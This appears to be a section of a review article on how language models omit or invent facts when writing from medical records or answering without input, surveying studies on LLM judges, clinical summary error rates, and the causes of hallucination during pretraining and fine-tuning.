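Language models have the same difficulty even when they don't have to judge what is important. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were missing. The best average F1 score was 71%. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong to the original, three of the models found nearly all of them in poems and at least 86% in computer code. The same models scored 57 points lower on average when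 looking for omissions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the reason is attention, which works on tokens, and a missing line has no tokens to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the scores by about 36 points, which supports this explanation. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. Placeholders don't help in checking a generated text, because whoever inserted them would already have to know what was missing.

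### LLM judges and missing facts

Many developers use a language model to judge another model's output, so this weakness can hide omissions from them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), a study by the team behind a commercial evaluation service, measured the problem on clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202.

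The eight simple judges tested differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they were asked once or eight times. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the flawed note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. In practice a judge sees only one note, and the results were even worse in that setting. When asked about completeness, judges that gave verdicts flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

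Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note helped, whereas changing the wording, taking more votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues implemented this fact-checking in two ways. In the first, a model worked in separate steps, extracting the facts without seeing the note, grading their importance and checking them one by one, and software flagged the note if a critical fact was absent. The second put the whole procedure into one prompt and let the model reason through it.

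| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge, score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best simple judge, verdict | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Facts listed and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

In further tests on a smaller set of pairs, most of the improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. A simple judge ranked omissions correctly 57% of the time. Giving it the list of facts raised this to 63%, and requiring separate verdicts raised it to 79%. When software combined the verdicts, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average verdict caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average, and notes with an omission still covered 92.9% of the facts on average, compared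 with 95.3% for complete notes.

Even the better methods miss most omissions. The separate steps caught none of the 57 omissions where the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere, although a reader of the whole note could often still find the information. Their score also ranked additions correctly in only 66% of pairs, because an invented fact does not reduce coverage of the real ones. The single prompt did not have this weakness.

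On 261 notes from commercial products, false alarms rose to 22% for the separate steps and 44% for the single prompt, partly because real notes leave out more than the constructed ones. After the researchers set a new threshold, the single prompt had a false-alarm rate of 5% and found 32% of the notes with a known omission. None of the notes contained structured fields, so the study does not directly test data-to-text generation. A table should be easier to check because its fields already form the list that the judge would otherwise have to extract.

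### Testing in both directions

Dušek and Kasner had used such a list for data-to-text generation years earlier. Their method relies on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A simple template turns each input fact into a sentence, and the checks then run in two directions:

- **Omissions:** for each fact fᵢ, does the generated text *y* entail fᵢ?
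- **Additions:** do all the facts together, f₁ … fₙ, entail *y*?

In one example, the input lists Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the generated text states that you can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area. The inference model gives a probability of 0.97 that the text entails the location but only 0.04 that it entails "Blue Spice is a pub", so the method reports an omission. The method also reports an addition, because the input facts do not mention children and the probability that they entail the text is only 0.11.

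A distortion normally fails both tests. If the text has "severe heart failure" where the record has "moderate", neither entails the other. The method therefore cannot distinguish a distortion from an omission combined with an unrelated addition, although the omission test does identify the affected field.

Dušek and Kasner's method agreed with a hand-written checking script on 91% of system outputs for E2E about whether a text had an omission, an addition, both or neither. On WebNLG, it agreed with human ratings of correct and incorrect texts in over 75% of cases. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and concluded that the method had been right in 45 of those from E2E and 42 of those from WebNLG. On human-written E2E texts, whose wording varies more, it agreed with expert labels in only 60% of cases. The inputs were also short, so the results are little guide to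 how the method would perform on records with hundreds of fields.

The omission test only makes sense if the text should state every fact the test checks. Basketball reports and discharge summaries must leave out most of the data, so Dušek and Kasner recommend testing them only for additions unless the selected facts are known. A hospital could supply that selection by listing the fields each summary must contain, such as current drugs, allergies and abnormal results. The test would then report a missing drug such as ramipril, but not a missing normal potassium value.

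## Error rates in text generated from medical records

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who report such studies. Differences between models explain only part of this range, because researchers also define errors differently, and some count sentences that contain an error while others count documents that do. Most clinical studies also use free text as input, such as doctors' notes or consultation transcripts, so their results apply only partly to models that read tables.

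### Fine-tuned models

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, isolated the effect of fine-tuning by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with and without it. The model read the brief hospital course from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and wrote a paragraph for the patient. One version had only a prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned another on texts that doctors had written for patients. Two clinicians, who did not know which version had produced a summary, independently marked every passage that contradicted the input or that the input did not support. The guidelines allowed general advice, such as taking medication as prescribed.

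Fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of errors. The right-hand column of the table shows a third version, trained by direct preference optimisation.

| Type of error | Prompted | Fine-tuned on doctors' texts | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Other unsupported content | 10 | 16 | 3 |
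| Contradiction of the input | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | **29** | **57** | **15** |

The entire increase came from additions, which rose from 21 to 50. We would expect this, because nearly all the unsupported passages that Hegselmann and colleagues found in doctors' texts of this kind were additions. Fine-tuning also raised the clinicians' average rating for fluency from 4.05 to 4.53, but lowered their rating for consistency with the input from 4.08 to 3.03.

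For the preference-trained version, software flagged medical terms in the model's summaries that were not in the input, and the model revised its own text. Training then favoured the revision over the original. Additions fell to seven, but there were still eight contradictions. This may be because matching terms works well for finding a drug that the input never mentions, but can easily miss a false statement about one that it does.

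Distortions were the main problem in a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 1,900 of 2,000 German reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Given a report's detailed findings, the models had to write the short impression that ends the report. A radiology resident then checked 100 impressions from each of the four best models against the findings, and consulted a senior neuroradiologist about discrepancies.

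Between 23% and 25% of the impressions contained a hallucination. About 45% of these errors gave the wrong side of the body and 31% the wrong vessel. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that models combine terms incorrectly because the reports repeat sides and vessel names so often. The findings and the impression belong to the same report, so there is probably less room for outside facts than in a discharge summary.

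The hallucination rate understates how often these impressions were wrong or incomplete. Mistral 7B named the treated vessel in 79 impressions, and 32 of those descriptions were not completely correct. When the findings contained important additional information, such as a complication, the four models mentioned it in only 25% to 38% of cases. In one example, all four left out a bleed during the procedure and stated that there had been no complications. Some of the original impressions were incomplete too, so the models may have learned to leave such information out.

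Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured safety instead of counting errors. They fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, twice on the same 28,673 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV to write take-home instructions for patients. One version was trained and tested with a 21-word prompt, and the other with a 587-word prompt that described the content and style of a good text. Two consultant physicians split 40 patients between them and rated both versions' texts for each patient. They judged 34 of the 40 short-prompt texts unsafe, compared with two of the 40 long-prompt texts. The ratings also depended on whether a text listed warning signs, so they are not hallucination rates.

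The length of the prompt probably does not explain the whole gap, because the short-prompt version seems to have barely learned the task. Every one of its outputs contained formatting symbols that the doctors' texts never used. Its outputs also overlapped less with the doctors' texts (a BLEU score of 0.8%) than those of five models that had a basic prompt and no fine-tuning (1.4% to 2.4%, in a smaller test). For a patient with vertigo, it wrote "Chief Complaint: worsening aphasia and hallucination", which is how a discharge summary begins, not a letter to a patient.

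Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write discharge summaries from patients' notes. They had 26,104 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and used 20,883 of them for training. They also built a checker that applies fixed rules and does not use a language model to reach its verdicts. It splits the summary and the record into propositions of the form

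p = (entity, attribute, value, time)

such as metoprolol, dose, 50 mg daily, at discharge. For each proposition in the summary, it finds the most similar one in the record and tests whether the two agree, for example on numbers, negation and the order of events.

Zeba and colleagues give no hallucination rate, but their other results imply that about 25% of propositions were unsupported. In a test on 3,786 propositions from 104 patients, the checker correctly accepted 2,340, or 82.34% of the supported ones, so about 2,842 were supported and 944 were not. Yet two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the records and gave 65 of them the top score for accuracy, defined as fully supported. If those 65 had no unsupported propositions, the other 39 would contain all 944, or about 24 each out of an average of 36. This is hard to believe, so the two evaluations probably applied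 different standards. The checker also flags facts that are missing from a summary, so some of the 944 may be omissions.

According to the same figures, the checker accepted 288 of the unsupported propositions, or 31%. It rejected 1,158 propositions, of which 502 were actually supported, so more than four in ten of its warnings to a hospital doctor would be false alarms.

### Prompted models and a hospital tool

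The lowest published rate comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and procedures. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The transcripts did not support 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%), and the doctors considered 84 of these errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant and should have been covered in the notes but were not. The doctors classed 286 of these omissions as serious. The researchers were testing their own note-writing system, and most of them worked for Tortus AI, according to their 2024 preprint.

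Of the 191 hallucinations, 54 came from one setup, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. With a structured prompt and no list, the model produced nine hallucinations for the same number of consultations, and omissions fell from 235 to 138. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect across 95 models and 87 clinical tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered the average score of 86% of the models. Intermediate steps give a model more opportunities to lose or change a fact before it writes the final text.

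Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, report rates that look far higher. They asked GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to summarize the doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and told the models not to add any information. Two emergency-medicine residents reviewed each summary and called an error a hallucination if the correct information was not in the note, and an inaccuracy if it was. This is close to the distinction between additions and distortions.

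| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (addition) | 64% | 42% |
| Inaccuracy (distortion) | 36% | 10% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

The newer model made far fewer distortions, but it left out relevant information in almost as many summaries as the older one. Most errors were minor. The average error scored 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more.

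Omissions also dominated the feedback on a tool that the software company Epic had built into the patient-record system at UC San Diego Health. The tool used the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarise notes that the doctor selected. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false information five times. In one case, a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as severe, but the summary called it moderate. The paper's discussion seems to reverse the two descriptions, but the physician's comment is explicit.

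These numbers include only what the physicians noticed and reported, so they are not error rates. Someone who knows the patient may spot a missing transplant assessment but overlook a plausible extra detail. The model also did not cause all of the omissions, because technical limits could keep relevant notes out of its input. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, and 27 comments concerned limits of this kind.

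### Why the rates differ so widely

The unit of counting makes the largest difference. Suppose that each sentence has the same probability *s* of containing a hallucination and that errors occur independently. The probability that a note with *n* sentences contains at least one is then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 1.47% of sentences contained an error, and the average note had 29 sentences. If errors occur independently, roughly 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹ ≈ 0.35).

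The assumption that errors are independent is not quite right, because one setup caused more than a quarter of them. Calculating separately for that setup and the other 17 gives 89% and 28% of notes with at least one error, or 31% overall. Errors may also cluster within a note, for instance when an invented diagnosis leads to an invented treatment plan, which would lower the figure further. The figure cannot exceed 42%, the share if each of the 191 errors were in a different note.

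Errors per document are easier to compare. The table gives this number for four models, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Published result | Errors per document |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, prompted model | 1.47% of sentences | 0.42 |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | 42% of summaries with additions, 10% with distortions | 0.58 |
| Eminovic and colleagues, fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 23% of impressions | At least 0.23 |
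| Zeba and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | About 25% of propositions (implied) | About 9 |

The two models made a similar number of errors per document, even though their published rates were 1.47% and 42%.

Comparing omission rates with hallucination rates can also mislead when their denominators differ. Asgari and colleagues divided hallucinations by the number of sentences in the notes, but omissions by the much larger number of sentences in the transcripts. By these percentages, omissions were a little more than twice as common as hallucinations. Per note, they were about nine times as common, with 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations.

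Even errors per document can be misleading when the documents differ in length. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025) had seven open models summarise 100 MIMIC-IV discharge reports in plain language, in at most 1,000 characters each. The table combines their counts of unsupported and contradicted facts, and the last column divides these errors by the average summary length.

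| Model | Average length in characters | Errors per summary | Errors per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 621 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 674 | 1.12 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 778 | 1.22 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA 7B | 993 | 1.22 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 1,010 | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| MistralLite 7B | 1,400 | 1.29 | 0.9 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 1,695 | 2.61 | 1.5 |

Relative to output length, five of the seven models made errors at nearly the same rate. Das and colleagues single out Phi-3 as the least reliable model, but it differed mainly in writing more. The models varied more in the kinds of error they made. DeepSeek-V2 contradicted the report 102 times and added unsupported facts 46 times, whereas every other model made more additions than contradictions. Das and colleagues do not explain how they identified the errors, so small differences in their table mean little.

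A study's definition of hallucination affects its error rate almost as much as the unit it counts. Williams and colleagues list 48 hallucinations by GPT-4. Seven were warnings about when to return to hospital, three told patients to continue their medication as prescribed, and three gave other follow-up instructions. The guidelines that Seethakantha and colleagues used would have allowed many of these as general advice. Another 15 filled gaps where software had removed personal details from the note before the study. A hospital using its own complete notes would not have those gaps, so part of the 42% rate comes from how researchers protect privacy.

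Alqahtani and colleagues compared the model's output with the doctor's instructions instead of the model's input. They counted clinical information in the output as a hallucination if the instructions did not include it, even if it was a correct fact from the discharge summary. In one output, they labelled the drug Valium a hallucination because the doctor's instructions did not mention it, but this does not show whether the output was faithful to the model's input.

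Using a newer or larger model reduces errors less consistently. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, but when Seethakantha and colleagues prompted GPT-5, a 2025 model, it made 36 errors on their task, compared with 29 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries as considerably more relevant (4.08 against 3.23), so it may have made more errors because it included more information. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

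Error rates also depend on the task. A consultation note can stay close to what the patient and doctor said, but a text for patients has to replace medical terms with everyday language, and the impression section of a report has to interpret the findings. Both of these require the model to write things that the input does not state word for word, so reviewers have to decide whether the input supports them.

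### Are sound clinical inferences errors?

The definition of hallucination can change a published error rate almost fourfold. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, April 2026), published under the name Augnito Research, argues that strict definitions penalise good medical reasoning. The researchers had a language model write notes from 100 consultation transcripts and had another model judge them under two sets of instructions. Under the first, the judge had to flag every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly, and it flagged 35.2%. Under the second, it could also accept paraphrases, standard summary phrases and reasonable medical inferences, and it had access to medical reference data. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

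Part of this difference clearly comes from the strict judge rejecting equivalent terms. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". Neither is an addition, because a faithful text may use different words for the same fact.

Diagnoses are harder to classify. In the paper's sample consultation, a patient who has taken ibuprofen for six months complains of burning stomach pain. The doctor orders tests, stops the ibuprofen and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, but never names a disease. The generated note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux disease. Vachhani and colleagues consider both valid inferences that belong in a good note. They warn that if evaluations count such inferences as errors, developers may train models to write notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete.

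One objection is that the doctor did not make this inference. A medical note is supposed to record what the doctor concluded, and this doctor had said only that tests were needed. The note nevertheless gives peptic ulcer disease as the assessment, without "possible" or "suspected". Another doctor who read it later would reasonably assume that a colleague had made the diagnosis.

Plausible additions are also the hardest to catch. The sample note gives the patient's age as 54, which the transcript never mentions. It also lists a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. Both details look routine, and a busy doctor could easily approve them. A doctor who had just seen the patient would be more likely to notice the paper's own examples of genuine hallucinations, which are a family history of colorectal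 cancer and an allergy that contradicts the transcript.

A plausible inference can also be dangerous. The most harmful hallucination that Williams and colleagues found scored 6 out of 7 for harm. After the software had removed part of an emergency note, GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably because of a stroke. The actual diagnosis was migraine. Stroke is a recognised cause of vertigo, so checking whether the text was medically plausible would not have exposed the error.

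The similar averages for the looser judge and the human annotators don't resolve the dispute either, because they could have flagged roughly the same number of claims without flagging the same ones. Asgari and colleagues applied a stricter standard. In one prompt, they told their model not to suggest causes for a condition unless the doctor had specified them, and 20 of the hallucinations they counted concerned causality.

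A stricter rule seems safer for a system that describes records. If a record gives a potassium value of 4.1 mmol/L, "normal potassium" follows from the value and the standard range. "Well-controlled heart failure" may be a reasonable guess for the same patient, but it depends on symptoms and examinations that the record does not contain. Evaluators could count such inferences separately from paraphrases and inventions, so that a hospital could decide which inferences to allow.

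### Medical models and structured records

Extra training on medical text could help a model understand a record, but it could also give the model more stored knowledge to fill gaps with. Few studies compare medical and general models on the same records. In one small comparison, BioMistral 7B, a version of Mistral 7B with additional medical training, hallucinated in 25 of 100 impressions, compared with 23 for a general version. The difference is not statistically significant, but Eminovic and colleagues, who ran the comparison, calculate that a test of this size has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. The general model was also a newer release of Mistral 7B, and fine-tuning both on the same 1,900 reports may have reduced earlier differences between them. Impressions from another medical model, OpenBioLLM 8B, overlapped less with the radiologists'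 impressions than those from any of the other six models, so the study did not evaluate them manually.

Wu and colleagues included several medical models among the 95 models they tested, but scored them on correct answers and overlap with reference texts, not on faithfulness to a record. There still seems to be no large comparison of medical and general models on faithfulness.

The clinical error rates above are also weak evidence about structured input, because the models all wrote from notes, reports or transcripts. Pator's test on simulated patient records is more relevant, but its output was a list of drugs, not a description. Some errors should be easier to detect with structured input. For example, if the side of a blocked artery were a separate field, a simple program could compare it with the generated text and catch the most common mistake in the thrombectomy study.

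Missing values may cause as much trouble in tables as in notes, because an empty field resembles the gaps that GPT-4 filled with invented details in the emergency notes. One possible precaution is to mark such fields "not recorded" and tell the model to repeat that label or leave the topic out. Asgari and colleagues tried something similar in a revised prompt, which told the model to write "unknown" if the transcript did not give the status of a medical problem. Serious hallucinations fell from four to one across 25 notes, but the new prompt also changed several other things, and the numbers are too small to show which change helped.

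## How hallucination without an input arises, and where it differs

When a field in a patient record is empty, a model can skip the topic, write that the value is missing, or invent one. A model answering from parametric knowledge alone has the same options when it has not stored the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

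### Facts that are rare in the training data

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably get someone's birthday right only if it has stored it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. They then made no progress for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. They learned facts about individuals only after that, and learned most slowly about the people who appeared least often. As soon as they knew these facts, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen.

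Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from how often facts appear in training. Suppose the training data contain ten statements about birthdays: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two other people. The singleton rate is the share of statements about someone mentioned exactly once, here 2/10. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, it is also roughly the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. If users' questions follow the same pattern, about 20% of them will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A random guess is right once in 365 times, so about 20% of the answers will be wrong. The two people mentioned once are used only to estimate how often questions will be about people missing from the data. They need not be among the errors, because a model can memorise a fact from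 a single mention.

Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. For *N* training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model gives statements the probabilities with which they occur. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.0%. The paper also describes a learning method that would have an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so the bound could be raised only slightly. With only 10,000 examples, the correction for chance is 0.90, so the bound falls below zero and rules out no error rate.

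A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because most training texts do give an answer. Pretraining tends to correct such miscalibration, because rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower the training loss whenever δ is not zero. The same process produces additions, such as the unrecorded diabetes, in text written from records. In both cases the model makes a certain kind of statement about as often as its training texts do, but lacks the information that made those statements true.

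Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the argument, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). According to *Innovation* (2026), that version makes a weaker claim, that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and a stronger one, that its error rate roughly equals the share of facts missing from its training data. Without an extra assumption about how probable different facts are, the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough.

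The argument also applies only to pretrained models that imitate their training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, output "I don't know" for everything else, and never hallucinate.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Training after pretraining could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers as simply right or wrong.

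They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is three points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

The effect is visible in the scores of current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score and Claude Fable 5.1 first by accuracy. The other figures in the table follow from the published ones.

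| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 37% | about 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (net score) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer it. The last row assumes the same answers under the higher penalty, although a model told about that penalty might decline to answer more often.

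### New facts in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts it had stored. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S using closed-book questions, which come without any supplied text. To find out which facts the model had stored, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

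The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions typically peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. The damage came with longer training, and a straight line described it well:

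accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

*K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should reach 40.6%, and learning the rest should lower this to 36.4%.

The loss was much larger for the model's best-known facts than on average. After training on unknown facts alone, the model still answered 95.6% of its best-known facts correctly at the early peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early avoids most of this loss. Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time gave a higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on those it always got right (40.5%), so leaving out everything unfamiliar is not quite the best policy.

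### Interference between similar facts

Several explanations fit these results. Training on unfamiliar facts might teach a model to answer whether or not it has stored the answer. New facts might push out old ones because the network has limited room, or they might damage only the stored facts that resemble them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues compared these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), mainly using the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

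In one experiment, a model learned the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the random labels never lowered it by more than 4. A shortage of capacity or a general habit of answering would have caused losses in both cases.

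They then mixed the two kinds of name. The table shows how similar the model's internal vectors for the invented places were to those for real cities before training, and how much accuracy on real places fell after training on 10,000 new facts.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
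| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a key vector *k* and each answer has an output vector *u*. One training step on a new subject with answer *a* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by approximately

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

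η is the size of the step, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan, because the two keys overlap. Enough of these changes can raise a wrong country's score above Italy's. The formula predicts the order of the losses but not their size. The similarity for random labels was almost two thirds of that for fully name-like places, yet the loss was only a fifth as large.

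Self-distillation provides another test. After one pass over known facts, the researchers saved a copy of the model. They then continued with both known and new facts, and added a penalty for moving away from the copy's word probabilities:

L = L_task + λ × KL(copy, model)

The KL term is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The next table shows the results of using this term and of training only part of the network. "Old facts" are facts the model had reliably answered before and that were not in the training set.

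| What training changes | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | 91% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |

Penalising changes in the weights helped much less than self-distillation, so the benefit of self-distillation does not come merely from slowing the model's learning. Self-distillation kept the internal vectors for old subjects about as stable as training on random labels did. Both results fit the interference account.

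In the experiments, an answer counts as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. The results therefore don't cover questions it could never answer. For those, fine-tuning might still teach a general habit of guessing.

### Weaker attention to the name in the question

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied attention instead. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a small model the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which every fact of one type, such as the subject of study, was new. Its accuracy on the facts of that type it had already learned fell by more than half.

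The model also attended less to the person's name and more to the other words of the question. A model that gives less weight to "Darreus Hsiao" and more to "What major did … study?" will tend to produce a common major instead of his. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Among test questions with the same meaning as the training questions, accuracy fell by 19 points when they shared 97% of their tokens with the training questions and by 7 points when they shared 62%.

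Dang and colleagues tested whether attention was a cause by penalizing changes in the attention layers' outputs. The penalty substantially reduced errors on the affected type of fact and on real-world questions. Ending training with a small batch of familiar facts also restored attention to names and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on familiar facts alone. However, Kaplan and colleagues found just as much forgetting when they trained only the feed-forward layers. The damage therefore does not require changes to the attention weights, although attention can still shift when its input vectors change.

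This could connect the two kinds of hallucination. In data-to-text generation, a model also has to attend to a few decisive tokens, such as "moderate" in the severity field, and not only to the words around them. An unsupported statement in a reference text, such as the one that places Michael Dahlquist in the band Silkworm, is a new fact in the sense of these studies, because neither the input nor the model's stored knowledge contains it. Training on many such statements could weaken attention to the field values, just as new facts weaken attention to names.

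The evidence for this link is indirect. Dang and colleagues describe their model as relying too much on "surrounding context", but they mean the wording of the question. Context-parametric inversion, the decline in a model's use of supplied passages during fine-tuning, sounds like the opposite effect. The two findings are compatible if training can shift attention away from whichever tokens carry the specific information, wherever they appear. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on the original reference texts and another on cleaned ones, then compare how much attention each pays to the relevant fields.

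### The two kinds side by side

The table gives the usual contrasts, and most of them have exceptions.

| | Text written from a record | Answer without an input |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A statement the input does not support, even if true | A false statement |
| Was the right answer available? | Yes, in the input | Only if the model has stored it |
| Part played by stored knowledge | It intrudes | It is missing |
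| What fine-tuning does | Teaches additions if the reference texts contain them, and changes reliance on the input | Damages stored facts if it teaches similar new ones |
| Omission | Possible and common | Usually undefined |
| How to check | Compare with the input | Find an outside source |
| What helps | Cleaner reference texts, training that requires the input, field-by-field checks | Search, credit for "I don't know", protection of stored facts |

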